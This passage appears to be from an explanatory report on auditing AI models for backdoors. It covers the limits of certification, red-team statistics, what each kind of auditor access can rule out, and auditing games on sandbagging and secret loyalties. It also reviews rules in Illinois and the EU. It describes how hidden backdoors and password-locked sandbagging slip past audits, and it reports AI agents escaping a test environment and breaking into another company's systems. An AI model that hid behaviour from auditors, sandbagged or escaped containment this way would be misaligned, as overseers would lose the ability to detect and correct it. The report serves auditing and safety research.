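A certifier could also use more than polynomial time. For a Fourier backdoor with a ten-coordinate key, a laptop could do the search. For Bogdanov and colleagues' deep networks with 784 input pixels, trying every key would take about 10²³⁶ attempts. Almost every honest network has keys too, so a certifier that rejected any network with a key would also reject almost all honest ones.

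The most practical option is to restrict the architecture so that robustness is easy to compute from the weights. Each layer has a norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If three layers have norms 1.2, 1.5 and 1, and the functions between them don't stretch distances, the whole network stretches them by at most 1.8. A trigger must then move the input by at least 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 to change the sign of a score of 0.9 and flip the answer, whoever trained the network.

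A certificate that bounds how much a network stretches distances between inputs rules out backdoors whose triggers are too short to change the output within that bound. This is consistent with the limit on certification, because if honestly trained networks pass the test, a network with such a backdoor would fail it, making the backdoor detectable. But the certificate covers only the property it states. Bogdanov and colleagues' networks can have a small bound on stretching and still contain a backdoor, because their key makes distant inputs produce nearly identical outputs.

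### What a red team's failure to find anything shows

Suppose a red team draws N test inputs independently from some distribution and the model passes every test. If it misbehaves on a fraction p of that distribution, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If an auditor runs N tests and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, where the 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. For 1,000 tests, that bound is about 0.3%. The bound assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure. If they recognize only one in five, it rises to 15/N.

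The bound applies only to the distribution the tests came from. Red teams usually don't sample at random, because a skilled tester finds rare failures much faster by following up on suspicious answers, so the bound doesn't apply to that kind of search.

Even a valid bound is almost no help in detecting a backdoor whose trigger contains a random 128-bit secret. A hundred million tests without a failure would lower the bound to 3 in 100 million, but the chance that any of them contained the secret would be about 3 × 10⁻³¹. A backdoored model would therefore pass as reliably as a clean one. An auditor who put the chance of such a backdoor at 5% before the tests should still put it at 5% afterwards.

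Black-box audits can also miss backdoors that don't use cryptography. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studied language models trained to encourage extreme actions that favor a particular politician, but only when users show that they hold certain extreme views. The 7-billion-parameter version did this in 69.5% of new conversations that met the condition. Auditors who didn't know which politician was involved used five black-box techniques at three levels of background knowledge, with 30 answers for each combination. None of the 450 answers revealed the behavior.

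If the answers were independent, the bound would be about 0.7%. When the auditors knew the politician, direct questioning exposed the behavior in 17% of answers. Both percentages can be correct because they describe different sets of conversations.

### What each kind of access can rule out

"White-box" access has more than one meaning in discussions of audits. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use it for access to weights, activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune. They put training data, documentation and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data and the training pipeline as part of white-box access. An agreement that promises white-box access should therefore list what the auditor will receive.

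| The auditor gets | A clean result can rule out | It can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Failures that are common on the kinds of input tried | A backdoor with a well-hidden trigger |
| Output probabilities | A specified bad response that is rare but possible on the inputs tried | A backdoor that leaves all outputs normal until triggered |
| Weights | Mechanisms that the auditor can recognize, such as an unobfuscated signature check | Gaussian pancakes or an obfuscated check |
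| Original weights | Any later change, if the two files are identical | A backdoor in the original, or one hidden among legitimate changes |
| Training data | Poisoned examples that the auditor can recognize | Edited weights, tampered random numbers or poison that looks harmless |
| Random seeds | Tampered random numbers, if a trusted party supplied the seeds | Poisoned data or later edits |
| A replayed training run | Any departure from the declared data, seeds and procedure | A backdoor that the declared data, seeds or procedure would produce |

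Auditors need far fewer samples if they can see a model's output probabilities. If a model gives a certain bad response to a prompt once in a million attempts, an auditor needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the auditor can run the prompt and response through the model once and calculate how likely the response was. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends this access because it lets evaluators estimate performance directly instead of by sampling. Access to probabilities doesn't help detect the signature backdoor, which changes them only when the input contains a valid signature.

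Original weights are useful mainly because they show where a model came from. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt. He stressed the need to know that nobody has changed the model between its release by the developer and its deployment.

A supplier could hand over training data and seeds that differ from the ones it used. An auditor can check this with a replay, which trains the model again and compares the weights, or with the cryptographic proofs of training discussed earlier. But replaying a large training run costs about as much as the original run, and small differences in the order of parallel arithmetic can prevent an exact match. Neither a replay nor a proof of training can rule out the Fourier backdoor if the supplier chose the seeds.

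### Evidence from auditing games

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than queries because a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything without further assumptions. In their example, a language model might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen, but one with access to activations can test whether a classifier can detect from the model's internal state that a user has revealed their politics. If it can't, the model is less likely to be using that information. However, the test needs examples with and without the property, and an auditor looking for a secret trigger doesn't have them.

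Researchers have also tested the value of access in games where one team hides something in a model and others look for it. Marks and colleagues ran one such game in 2025. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to queries through an API (an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs) did not. The second team lacked both the weights and the data, so this comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

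The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. Two of the five models did this, performing poorly on some tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless but had quirks, such as switching languages, meant to confuse the auditors.

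The auditors spent 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' activations, and classified only one of the five models correctly. After another 80 hours in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Some harmless models improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. As with backdoors, removing the hidden behavior was easier than showing that it was there. Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for other reasons. With so few models and a single team of auditors, the game also can't provide reliable detection rates.

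In some comparisons, black-box methods do better than white-box ones. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigated 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. The agent made ten guesses about each model, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. None of the white-box tools did as well, and one that pushed the model's activations toward honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

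But many of these behaviors appear in ordinary conversations, so an auditor can find them without a key. The results also depended on how the researchers trained the models. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained with documents describing the behavior, but gave little advantage on models trained with demonstrations and then trained more strongly not to confess. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms.

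Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how far extra queries can replace access to a model's internals. In one experiment, they trained small classifiers to recognize when a language model was lying. With 3,000 transcripts but no activations, the AUROC was 0.90 (0.5 is chance). With activations from one layer, 100 transcripts were enough for 0.92. But the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new types of lies, even with the most transcripts and full access.

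Another experiment looked at developers who cheat by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor's classifier could do no better than chance when it had only the final answers, regardless of the number of queries. It did better when it had access to the model's raw score and some of its internal layers.

These trade-offs between queries and code access don't apply to backdoors with cryptographic keys. No feasible number of extra queries can make up for not seeing the code of a signature backdoor, and even seeing the code doesn't help detect the Fourier backdoor.

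Access to training data can help where queries fail. In Lamerton and Roger's study, an AI monitor read 100 random training conversations and rated how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the training data was poisoned, the monitor gave its top rating to five poisoned conversations and two harmless ones. When 3.125% was poisoned, it gave that rating to one poisoned conversation and two harmless ones. At two false alarms per 100 conversations, an auditor screening a million would have about 20,000 false alarms to check. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to write poisoned data that such a monitor would not notice.

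### Does the threat require an expert trainer?

One objection to applying the theory in practice is that it concerns unusually capable attackers. To plant a backdoor that is provably hidden from white-box auditors, an attacker must choose a network's random numbers, add noise to its weights or insert a check before obfuscation. Someone who only adds poisoned documents to public training data can do none of these. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect spectral methods to usually detect backdoors planted by poisoning.

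Known practical backdoors often leave traces. Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed-output backdoors it was tested on, and several backdoored image classifiers lost enough accuracy to reveal the backdoor. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft has not seen any attackers use its own technique for hiding a backdoor in a few neurons. *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that white-box tests can often detect backdoors that queries miss, although attackers can design around particular tests. It recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data.

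This objection is strongest when the suspect is an outsider. If the auditor is checking the developer itself, the possible attacker is an expert with full control over training. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, since nobody would find a successful undetectable backdoor by examining the model.

A dishonest developer may not need an elaborate backdoor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most current third-party evaluations give evaluators only black-box access. A backdoor based on a plain signature check would get past those evaluations, and much cruder ones might too. Giving auditors the weights wouldn't make every backdoor detectable, but it would force the developer to use a harder method.

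### What current rules let auditors see

Voluntary audits can be very restricted. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

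Some proposals would place outside evaluators inside AI companies for longer periods. Goyal and colleagues expect these "embedded evaluators" to have significant access, but see a trade-off with the independence of a larger group of outside auditors. Which backdoors they could rule out would depend on which rows of the access table their agreement covered and whether they arrived before training started.

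In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

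The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. An auditor checks whether the developer has complied and gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the task. The text doesn't specifically mention access to weights, training data or seeds. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

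The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes, including changes by its own staff. An auditor could therefore find, without examining the model, that an employee had an opportunity to plant a backdoor. The duty to report incidents is narrower, because an unauthorized change to the weights counts as a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. Finding a dormant backdoor would not by itself meet that definition.

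European regulators can ask for much more. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate general-purpose AI models and appoint independent experts to do it. It can use this power when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, as the text on ai-act-law.eu sets out. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out what access it may demand:

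- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using the model;
- any level of access that the company's own employees have.

The Commission can also order the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This makes it harder for a dishonest company to recognize the evaluators' queries and treat them differently. The list of access types doesn't mention training data or random seeds, but it isn't exhaustive, and employee-level access might include both.

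Even with all the EU's powers, the Commission's evaluators would not find a Fourier backdoor in a finished model. Preventing one requires controlling the random numbers before training begins, and the evaluators would usually arrive too late for that. An Illinois auditor could check that a developer had taken this step, but only if the developer had included it in its framework.
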